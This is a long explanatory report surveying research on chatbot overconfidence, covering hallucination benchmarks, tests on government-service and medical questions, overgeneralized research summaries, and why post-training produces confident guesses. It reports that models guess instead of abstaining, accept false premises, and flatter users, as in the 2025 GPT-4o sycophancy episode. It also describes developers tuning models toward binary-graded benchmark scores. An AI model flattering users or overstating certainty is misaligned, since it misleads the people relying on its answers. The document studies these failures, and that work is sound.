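Fable 5.1 also clearly answers questions when it should abstain. It got 67.2% of the questions right and declined to answer only 6.6%, or about one in five of those it didn't get right.

Even so, wrong answers have become less common at the top of the ranking, mainly because the best models know more. The highest share of right answers on the old questions rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67% in September 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking for the old questions, the best net score reached 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up from 4.8 at the start. When Fable 5 set a record in June, Artificial Analysis put it down to accuracy and not to fewer hallucinations. (Fable 5's results are not entirely its own, because Anthropic's safety filters passed 9% of the questions on to Opus 4.8.)

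In November 2025, almost all models therefore usually answered questions even when they lacked the information. Fable 5.1 still did so in September 2026. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon do not, so the behaviour is avoidable in language models.

### Questions about rules and benefits

Many more people ask chatbots about taxes, benefits or their rights as tenants than about a farm in a 1963 court case, and a wrong answer to these common questions can cost them money.

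Researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British organization that works on the use of data, built CitizenQuery-UK, a set of more than 22,000 questions and answers about government services, generated by computer from the official website gov.uk. They used it to compare how factual 11 models' answers were, how often the models abstained and how long-winded they were. They concluded that AI is "not brave enough" to say "I don't know", and that this badly undermines the accuracy and usefulness of its answers. They argue that giving no advice about government services is better than giving bad advice.

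They also found that models of every type and size could do the task, and they expect further improvement. But performance varied a lot from one question to another, so a run of good answers did not reliably predict another. The models also tended to write far too much, and making them write less was not a simple fix because the shorter answers sometimes contained more mistakes. The length and detail of an answer therefore don't necessarily show whether it is based on knowledge or guesswork.

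The questions and answers in this test are synthetic, so the questions may be tidier than those real people ask. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, used far fewer questions but examined the answers more closely. The charity's staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the report, they assessed by hand the replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple matters of fact to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the answers were accurate, up to date, consistent and balanced, and whether the chatbots expressed uncertainty and cited good sources.

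On many of the questions the chatbots were reliable and accurate. None repeated the central piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions, which is a good result, since false claims on those subjects are common online. The recurring faults were less obvious:

- Chatbots presented old information as current, or failed to notice that a policy or a figure had changed.
- Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.
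- They were inconsistent in attributing claims to sources.
- In a handful of cases the answers were not consistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

The first two faults differ slightly from guessing. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate, or gives the English rule to a reader in Scotland, has a real fact that is correct for another time or place. "I don't know" would be the wrong reply, but the answer is an overstatement unless it includes "as of April last year" or "in England". A test like AA-Omniscience is designed to avoid this problem by asking only questions that have a single right answer and include all the necessary context.

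Asking a chatbot the same question every day can also expose errors that a single reply would not. If it gives two different answers to a question whose true answer has not changed, at least one of them is wrong. Someone who asks only once sees one firm answer and has no way of knowing that the next day's will be different.

The consumer organization Which? found similar gaps a year earlier. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports a September 2025 test in which experts assessed 228 replies from six AI tools to 40 common questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. The tools were good at compiling readable summaries, and Laughlin considers them very useful for basic research. But they often overlooked differences between the parts of the UK, especially on legal questions, and seldom advised users to consult a professional.

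One question was about a customer's rights when broadband is slower than promised. The telecoms regulator Ofcom's code of practice lets customers leave a contract without penalty in some cases, but it is voluntary and not all providers have signed it. The answers from ChatGPT, Meta AI and the AI summaries in Google's search results all missed this. The Meta AI and Google answers also stated that a customer could leave any provider free of charge, and a person who acted on that could be charged for leaving.

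### Questions that contain a mistake

Sometimes a question assumes something false, and the right reply is to point that out rather than answer or say "I don't know". The testers at Which? put a deliberate mistake or some garbled wording in one question on each subject. For money, they asked how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA, or individual savings account, protects savings from tax up to a yearly limit, which was £20,000.

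ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot didn't correct the £25,000 figure and gave advice on investing the full amount, which could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all corrected it, and the last two also suggested what to do with the extra £5,000.

This mistake probably has little to do with missing knowledge. The limit is easy to find, and a chatbot that overlooks it in one question may well state it correctly when asked directly. The chatbot fails by accepting the user's figure without checking it. The effect is similar to that of sycophancy, since the user keeps the mistaken belief, but nobody had pressed the chatbots to agree. Measures of confidence can miss the mistake completely, because a model could be rightly certain that its investment advice is sound in general, even though the advice relies on an allowance that doesn't exist.

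A single question, asked once, can't show which tools are better at this, and several generations of models have since replaced GPT-5, ChatGPT's default at the time. Three chatbots did notice the mistake, however, so chatbots in 2025 were well able to do so.

### Medical cases with missing information

Doctors often have to act before they know what is wrong. They keep a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and shorten it as test results come in. A chatbot that names one disease too early may stop its user from considering the others, even if its guess is right.

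Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested each of 21 models three times on 29 written patient cases, assessing five areas of clinical reasoning. *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) reports that the models generally got the final diagnosis right but did much worse at producing and maintaining a broad list of possibilities. The researchers said the models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Grading only the final diagnosis would have missed this problem. Models designed for reasoning did only slightly better.

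Maximin Lange of King's College London and colleagues noticed that a model would give a fluent recommendation for a patient unlike any it had been validated on, with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case. Lange says a thoughtful doctor would have asked for more information. His group has developed a framework called BODHI that is meant to make models ask for context and hedge. In tests on written cases rather than in real clinics, BODHI raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%.

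In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the same weakness by giving five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. All five models are now old, and the newest was GPT-5.

In their first experiment, the researchers added warnings to the medical questions. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest told the model to answer cautiously if it was uncertain. Confidence hardly changed. The warnings did not justify lower confidence, because they left the medical content of the questions unchanged and the models answered about as many correctly as before. The researchers' conclusion that the models failed to respond to uncertainty is therefore doubtful. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so a larger drop would have made its calibration worse.

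In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers replaced the right answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows four of the five models. It omits Llama 3 8B because the published rates for that model are inconsistent with one another.

| Model | Original questions: accuracy | Original questions: confidence | Right answer removed: chose "insufficient information" | Right answer removed: confidence | Right answer removed: wrong with over 80% confidence |
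|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% | 76% |

All four models chose a wrong treatment or diagnosis far more often than they abstained, although they were given the option to abstain. The wording of that option, "insufficient information", may explain part of this. It did not really fit the questions, which contained as much information as before. Only the right answer was missing from the list. A doctor who knew the right answer would look for "none of the above" and, if that was not listed, might reasonably pick the closest alternative. The models therefore probably abstained less often than they would for a patient whose test results had not yet arrived.

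GPT-5's results also show why abstention and stated confidence need separate tests. It was the most accurate of the four models and the best calibrated on the original questions, but it abstained least often, half as often as GPT-4o. A doctor who saw only the chosen answers would therefore have had less warning from GPT-5 than from the older model. Its stated confidence gave more warning. It fell by 12 points when the answer was missing, while GPT-4o's fell by 5, and only 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers came with confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. Even so, a doctor who saw the confidence scores would not have had enough warning, since GPT-5's average confidence was still 50 points higher than the share of its choices that counted as right.

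## Do chatbots exaggerate what the evidence shows?

Many chatbots exaggerate when they summarize medical research, some far more than others. There is much less evidence that they are too enthusiastic, in the sense of making findings sound better than they are.

The main evidence on exaggeration is a study by Peters and Chin-Yee, who had ten models write 4,900 summaries. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts and 600 summarized full articles. Half of the abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Two researchers marked a text as broad if it stated any result as a generic claim, in the present tense or as advice. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, marked 100 of the texts and largely agreed.

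One of the medical abstracts concerned a procedure for patients who might lose a limb because of poor blood flow and who had no conventional treatment left. The researchers reported that it "was safe and could be performed successfully". In DeepSeek's summary, the procedure "is a safe and effective treatment option" that offers "significant benefits in amputation-free survival and limb salvage". The meaning has changed in several places:

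- "Was" has become "is", so a result about the patients in one study now covers all patients of that kind.
- "Could be performed successfully" has become "effective". The original wording means that doctors managed to carry out the procedure, and the new wording means that it helps patients.
- "Treatment option" suggests that doctors should consider using it. Peters and Chin-Yee classed this as a move from description to advice.
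- The benefits are not in the original sentence at all, although results elsewhere in the abstract may support them.

The summary did keep one important limit, that the patients had no conventional alternative.

### How often the models broadened a result

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the results for six newer models that summarized all 100, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

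| Model | Broad summaries, simple request | Broadened, of 80 restricted abstracts | Narrowed, of 20 broad abstracts | Broad summaries, accuracy requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) | not tested |
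| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) | 24 |

The study's best-known result is that the three worst models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the number of broad summaries minus the 20 abstracts that were already broad. The lowest is DeepSeek's with a simple request (46 − 20 = 26), and the highest is LLaMA 3.3's with a request for accuracy (93 − 20 = 73).

Peters and Chin-Yee point out that, in raw counts, models broadened conclusions far more often than they narrowed them. But four times as many abstracts could be broadened as narrowed, so percentages are a fairer comparison. By that measure, LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o still leaned heavily towards broad claims, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly leaned either way. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Tang and colleagues found that models summarizing medical evidence sometimes overstated the results and sometimes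 made them ambiguous.

The three Claude models tested had the best results, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often it generalized broadly. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote only one fewer broad summary than ChatGPT-4.5, which the researchers count among the models that overgeneralize. The number of broad summaries also rose with each Claude version, from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the request was simple.

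Newer models from other developers also mostly did worse than older ones. The cleanest comparison is between LLaMA 2, which wrote 51 broad summaries, and LLaMA 3.3, which wrote 89. The researchers accessed both models in the same way and at the same settings. However, ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent OpenAI model in the study, did better than ChatGPT-4o. The researchers tested the newer models in March 2025, and the developers have since replaced all of them, so the rates may not hold for the chatbots of late 2026.

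### What the counts consist of

The counts include trivial changes as well as serious ones. A generic claim is in the present tense by definition, and advice nearly always is, so in practice a text counted as broad if it stated any result in the present tense. The detailed figures for the four older models fit this, since in every condition the number of summaries that went from restricted to broad exactly equals the number that went from past to present tense.

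Some of these changes went beyond tense. With a simple request, the older models introduced a generic claim in 7% to 27% of their summaries of all 200 abstracts. The most dangerous change, from description to advice, occurred in at most 5% of summaries in any condition, and the models changed advice into description about as often. Peters and Chin-Yee did not publish the same breakdown for the newer models.

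The results also depend on how cautious the original abstracts were. Leading medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, while general science journals do not. Of the 100 general science abstracts, 88 already contained a broad conclusion (calculated by subtracting the medical abstracts from the total). With a simple request, the older models wrote between 83 and 91 broad summaries of those abstracts, so on balance they added almost no broad conclusions. They exaggerated mainly where the source was cautious. That caution matters in medicine because it may change how a doctor treats a patient.

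### Asking for accuracy

The researchers tried three requests. The first only asked for a summary. The second told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". This phrase had improved accuracy on other tasks in earlier research, but it made no significant difference overall here. The third told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, and it made the problem worse, with the odds of a broad conclusion 1.9 times as high as with the first request (margin of error 1.1 to 3.3).

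DeepSeek changed the most, from 46 broad summaries to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with a fall from 31 to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who can't help thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they say that this remains to be tested. Length could be another explanation. A single present-tense result makes a whole summary count as broad, so if asking for accuracy led to longer summaries, they would have had more chances to contain one. The statistical analysis did not adjust for length. Whatever the reason, a user who adds "be accurate" to a request has no grounds for assuming that it helped.

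Lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. However, chatbot apps generally don't let people change this setting.

### Must a summary leave out the limits?

When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized 100 medical articles, their summaries were significantly broader than the articles themselves. Summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for other specialists, were not. Any summary has to leave out some details, such as the dose of a drug or the length of a trial, but the comparison with experts suggests that this alone does not explain the models' broader claims.

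Peters and Chin-Yee express the difference between the models and the experts as an odds ratio of 4.85. The odds of a broad conclusion are the share of summaries that contain one divided by the share that don't:

odds ratio = odds in the models' summaries ÷ odds in the human summaries.

The researchers describe this result as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because 4.85 is a ratio of odds. If 40% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, their odds would be 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67, and the models' odds would be 4.85 × 0.67 = 3.23. That corresponds to a share of 3.23 ÷ 4.23 = 76%, less than twice the human share. The ratio is also an average across models that differed widely. The regression results imply an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models.

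The experts' summaries show that a writer can be brief without broadening a result. Many of the changes save almost no space, since "was" is barely longer than "is" and "in one trial" adds only three words. But the objection has some force when the reader is not an expert, because a chatbot then can't leave part of the context to the reader, as specialists can. Members of the public also want to know what a result means for them now, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that telling them sometimes requires broad statements. Other human writers may also do worse than these specialists. University press offices, for example, have more reason to exaggerate.

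### How people read "statins reduce the risk"

The harm a generic claim does depends on how readers interpret it. "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" could refer to some, most or all patients. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) presented this sentence and 17 other conclusions from psychology and medicine to 432 people, and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 runs each. Each conclusion appeared as a bare generic claim, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

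Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was, both on five-point scales. The table shows how ratings of the bare generic claims differed from those of laypeople (people without a postgraduate degree).

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
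| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Researchers in the relevant fields interpreted the claims more narrowly than laypeople did, and the models' ratings were higher than either group's. Peters and colleagues see a risk that a model will interpret a scientist's generic claim much more broadly than the scientist intended and repeat the broader claim in a summary.

But the higher ratings may be correct. Much evidence shows that statins prevent heart attacks, and DeepSeek's output often cited established knowledge or related findings. The researchers did not check which of the 18 conclusions were true or how broadly they applied. The ratings also don't reliably predict how a model will write. When the researchers asked for the best way to report a significant, medium-sized effect, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked "XYZ is an effective treatment" in only two of 50 runs, although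 it had given the widest ratings.

ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim that XYZ is an effective treatment in 26 of 50 runs, and "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" in the other 24. Of the people who chose a wording, 6% picked the bare claim and 64% picked "this study suggests". Several criticized the bare claim as overconfident, while ChatGPT-5's output tended to justify it as confident, direct and easy for non-experts to use. So at least one leading model chose the firmer wording more often than people did. This comparison is closer to a test of style than anything in the summaries study, though it rests on a single question.

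Keeping the past tense would not fully protect lay readers either. They took past-tense results to apply much more widely than the researchers did, and only somewhat less widely than generic claims. The tense changes that make up so much of the count for summaries therefore probably matter more to doctors than to patients. Across all groups, participants rated past-tense results very slightly more credible than generic claims, so writers need not worry that the past tense sounds weak.

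### Does a warmer tone make answers less accurate?

The studies of summaries and generic claims provide little evidence about tone, which matters because people respond to it. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that users tend to trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when it is wrong.

Warmth can also reduce accuracy directly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this by experiment:

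1. They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer, more empathetic style with the same content.
2. They trained five models on the rewritten replies. The models ranged from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o.
3. They gave the original and the warm versions the same questions, on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.
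4. They repeated the questions with additions, such as a statement that the user was sad or a mistaken guess at the answer.

Warm models made more errors on all four kinds of question. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.4 points, though their abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, so the increase is substantial.

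The gap was wider when users included a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals. When users said they were sad, the gap was 11.9 points even without a false belief.

The researchers checked whether any further training would have done the same damage. They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warm style, not the extra training, caused the harm. The warm models still scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on one test. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without any extra training,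 had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The study by Ibrahim and colleagues is good evidence that developers can't always change a model's tone without affecting its accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about enthusiasm. They measured warmth by how much a text resembled the way people talk to friends rather than strangers, and sympathy for someone who is sad differs from excitement about a research finding. They also counted wrong answers, not overstated ones. Because they made the warm models themselves, the results don't show how much accuracy, if any, commercial chatbots lose through their friendly tone.

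### Where flattery and overstatement differ

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that ChatGPT was praising almost anything they wrote. OpenAI said that the replies not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Its usual tests before the release had given good results, and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. One cause was a training change that gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

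The episode doesn't show that chatbots exaggerate evidence. A chatbot that calls a poor business plan brilliant flatters the user without misreporting any research.

One way to distinguish sycophancy from overstatement is to change the user's opinion and keep the question the same. If one user hopes that coffee is safe and another is convinced that it is harmful, a sycophantic chatbot will tell the first that it is safe and the second that it is harmful. A chatbot that only overstates the trial's findings will give both users the same exaggerated answer. The broad claims found in the study of summaries were not sycophancy of this kind, because the requests contained no opinion for a model to agree with. A chatbot can also make both errors at once, as when it exaggerates the trial's good news to a user who loves coffee.

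Flattery is more common on some subjects than others. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Most of these questions have no checkable answer, so the figures don't measure how often Claude flatters people in factual answers.

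### How much of the charge is measured?

Researchers have measured that many chatbots of early 2025 stated medical results too broadly, but the idea that chatbots are too enthusiastic about evidence in general is still mostly an impression. A broad claim is not necessarily favourable. In one summary, ChatGPT-4 overgeneralized an experiment's results into the claim that climate disinformation "significantly undermines" people's belief in climate change, which is hardly enthusiastic. The DeepSeek summary of the limb procedure was both broad and favourable. Peters and Chin-Yee did not count how many of the broadened claims made a result sound better and how many made it sound worse.

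*Feedback Forensics* (2025) offers software that uses an AI annotator to identify personality traits in models' replies and in the human feedback that encourages them. Such software could show that one chatbot is more upbeat than another, but finding out whether either exaggerates would also require comparing their replies with the evidence.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, give models only the information available when each trial began, and ask for the probability of success. The paper predicts that models will overestimate this probability for trials that failed, because they learn from journals, which publish successes more readily than failures.

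As with overconfidence, proof that models are too optimistic about trials would have to show that their average forecast across all the trials, not just the failed ones, exceeds the share that succeeded. The trials would also have to be too recent for the models to have learned their results in training.

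## Why does training produce confident guesses?

Language models guess because no training text contains every fact, and because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Post-training also makes the guesses sound more certain, probably because human raters, and the software trained on their ratings, tend to rate hedged answers lower. There is much less evidence that training rewards enthusiasm.

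The best-known explanation of the guessing comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI. They argue that a base model is bound to make some false statements, and that post-training fails to remove them because of how developers grade models. The fourth author, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. It consists of proofs and a survey of tests, with no training experiments.

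### Why a base model makes mistakes

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which learns to imitate its training text, will usually produce some false statements even if all of its training text is true. In their proof, they compare producing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones.

Imagine a quiz about birthdays. Half the items are true statements, which come up as often as they do in the training text, and half are false statements picked at random. A base model can take this quiz without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement as true if its probability is above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. With T for the number of true ones, the result is

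share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of quiz items it misjudges − T/F − δ.

For birthdays T/F is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If it is close to zero, the proof works like this:

1. Suppose the model accepts 5% of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/F, so together they have a probability of more than 5%, and the model will generate them more than 5% of the time.
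2. Suppose it also rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text. A calibrated model gives rejected statements the same total probability as the training text does, which is 10%. Hardly any of this can go to true statements, because each gets at most 1/F, so nearly all of it goes to false ones.
3. The model therefore generates false statements at least about 15% of the time. Its error rate on the quiz, where each kind of statement makes up half the items, is half of 5% + 10%, or 7.5%.

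If a model has never read about a person, it can do no better than give every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the quiz wrong. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364 = 99.7% for the model's own statements about this person. A randomly guessed date is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

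Calibration here means only that the model generates the statements above the threshold about as often as they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to achieve this because it adjusts the model to give the training text a high probability. If the model gave all those statements too much or too little probability, scaling their probabilities up or down together would improve the fit, and training would normally find such a simple change.

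A base model that never made a false statement would therefore be badly calibrated in this sense. Such a system is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a calculator and a database to answer a fixed set of questions, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would not hallucinate, but it would imitate human writing poorly. So the proof applies to base models that imitate their training text well, and an assistant could avoid the errors by abstaining.

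Better models can also eliminate some errors. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process text as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Reasoning doesn't help with facts that can't be worked out, such as a stranger's birthday.

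### Facts that appear only once

How often a base model has to guess depends on how many facts are rare in its training text. Einstein's birthday appears there many times, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. For a given kind of fact, such as birthdays, the singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements of such facts. If a text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it, the singleton rate is 20%.

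Alan Turing found that the share of facts that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, there is about a 20% chance that another birthday statement from the same sources would concern a person whose birthday had not come up before. The model can only guess at these birthdays, and it will nearly always guess wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that one should expect a base model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts in this case.

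The exact theorem is a little weaker. For N training statements, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million statements but only about 8% for one million. The 20% rule is therefore an approximation for very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can reach an error rate of about the singleton rate, so the estimate is not far too low.

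The theorem explains why base models make false statements, but it does not explain overconfidence. A base model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, and then writes one of them, has perfectly calibrated token probabilities, but the reader sees only the date. People who write down a birthday rarely add "probably", so a model that imitates them will also leave it out, and a blind guess will look the same as a well-known birthday such as Einstein's.

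### Why guessing pays on most tests

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. If two models know the same facts, one that guesses when unsure will score higher on average than one that abstains.

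Kalai and colleagues examined ten major tests and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The nine include Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

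In a summary on OpenAI's website of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the other figures, with a point subtracted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

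Under binary grading, o4-mini scored two points higher than the other model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Out of every hundred questions, it answered 24 correctly, guessed wrong on 75 and abstained on one.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading a test doesn't itself change a model. Their explanation depends on developers training models to do well on these tests, or choosing the versions that do. That is plausible, because developers advertise their scores and customers compare them. But developers can resist this pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which scored slightly lower than its predecessor but made far fewer errors, when the main tests still used binary grading.

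### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target, t, in its instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above the target.

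For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Kalai and colleagues give the penalty as 2, which does not fit their formula. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the average score whenever confidence was above two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would do better by ignoring the instruction to abstain.

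The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Target | Penalty | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (binary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Several Indian entrance exams do, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues' main additions are to state the confidence target openly and to use it in the most popular tests rather than in special tests of hallucination. Stating the target in the instructions lets one model do best at every target level by adjusting when it abstains. Otherwise, the ranking favors whichever model happens to have the right level of caution for the hidden target.

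The rule works only as well as the model estimates its chance of being right. A model that estimates a 90% chance but is right 70% of the time will answer when the target is 75% and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. This loss gives its developer a reason to correct the overconfidence, which binary grading does not. But the rule does not affect wording, because an answer earns the same score whether the model writes "probably" or "certainly".

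### Calibration before and after post-training

The classic evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability it assigned to each letter, and plotted that probability against how often the letter was right. The two matched closely before post-training, but much less closely after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that uses rewards.

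Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in six models newer than GPT-4 whose developers have released both the base model and the finished assistant. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The calibration errors below are based on token probabilities for all four options.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
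|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 4 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 4 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 6 points | 42 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 10 points | 25 points |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated, with the average calibration error rising by 15.8 points. The researchers also gave the finished assistants the questions as plain text, without the chat format that labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. The error was still 13.1 points higher than for the base models, so the format accounted for less than 3 points of the increase.

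These figures concern token probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of research on how models express doubt, cites a 2023 finding that training on human preferences worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved that of stated percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the calibration of stated percentages also worsened in all six models, with the average error rising from 39 to 61 points. Their test was unusually demanding because they asked each model for its confidence in each of four options, three of which were always wrong. Post-training's effect on the confidence a model states in its chosen answer is therefore less certain than its effect on token probabilities.

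### Do raters mark down doubt?

In much of post-training, human raters compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like a new answer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. If the raters dislike hedges, the chatbot will learn to avoid them.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this dislike at each stage. They first tested nine models from 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude, on 284 MMLU questions with 49 prompts. When the prompt just asked the question, only about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When it asked the models to express how certain they were, 65% did, and expressions of certainty were more common than hedges.

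Forty-seven percent of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged answers, so the wording carried some information. In a separate experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, so leaving out the hedge has much the same effect as adding "I'm certain".

The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. Base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and so did a GPT-3 model trained only on example answers. Models trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than they hedged.

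A reward model from the OpenAssistant project had the expected bias against hedging. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", so that the accuracy of the answer could not affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

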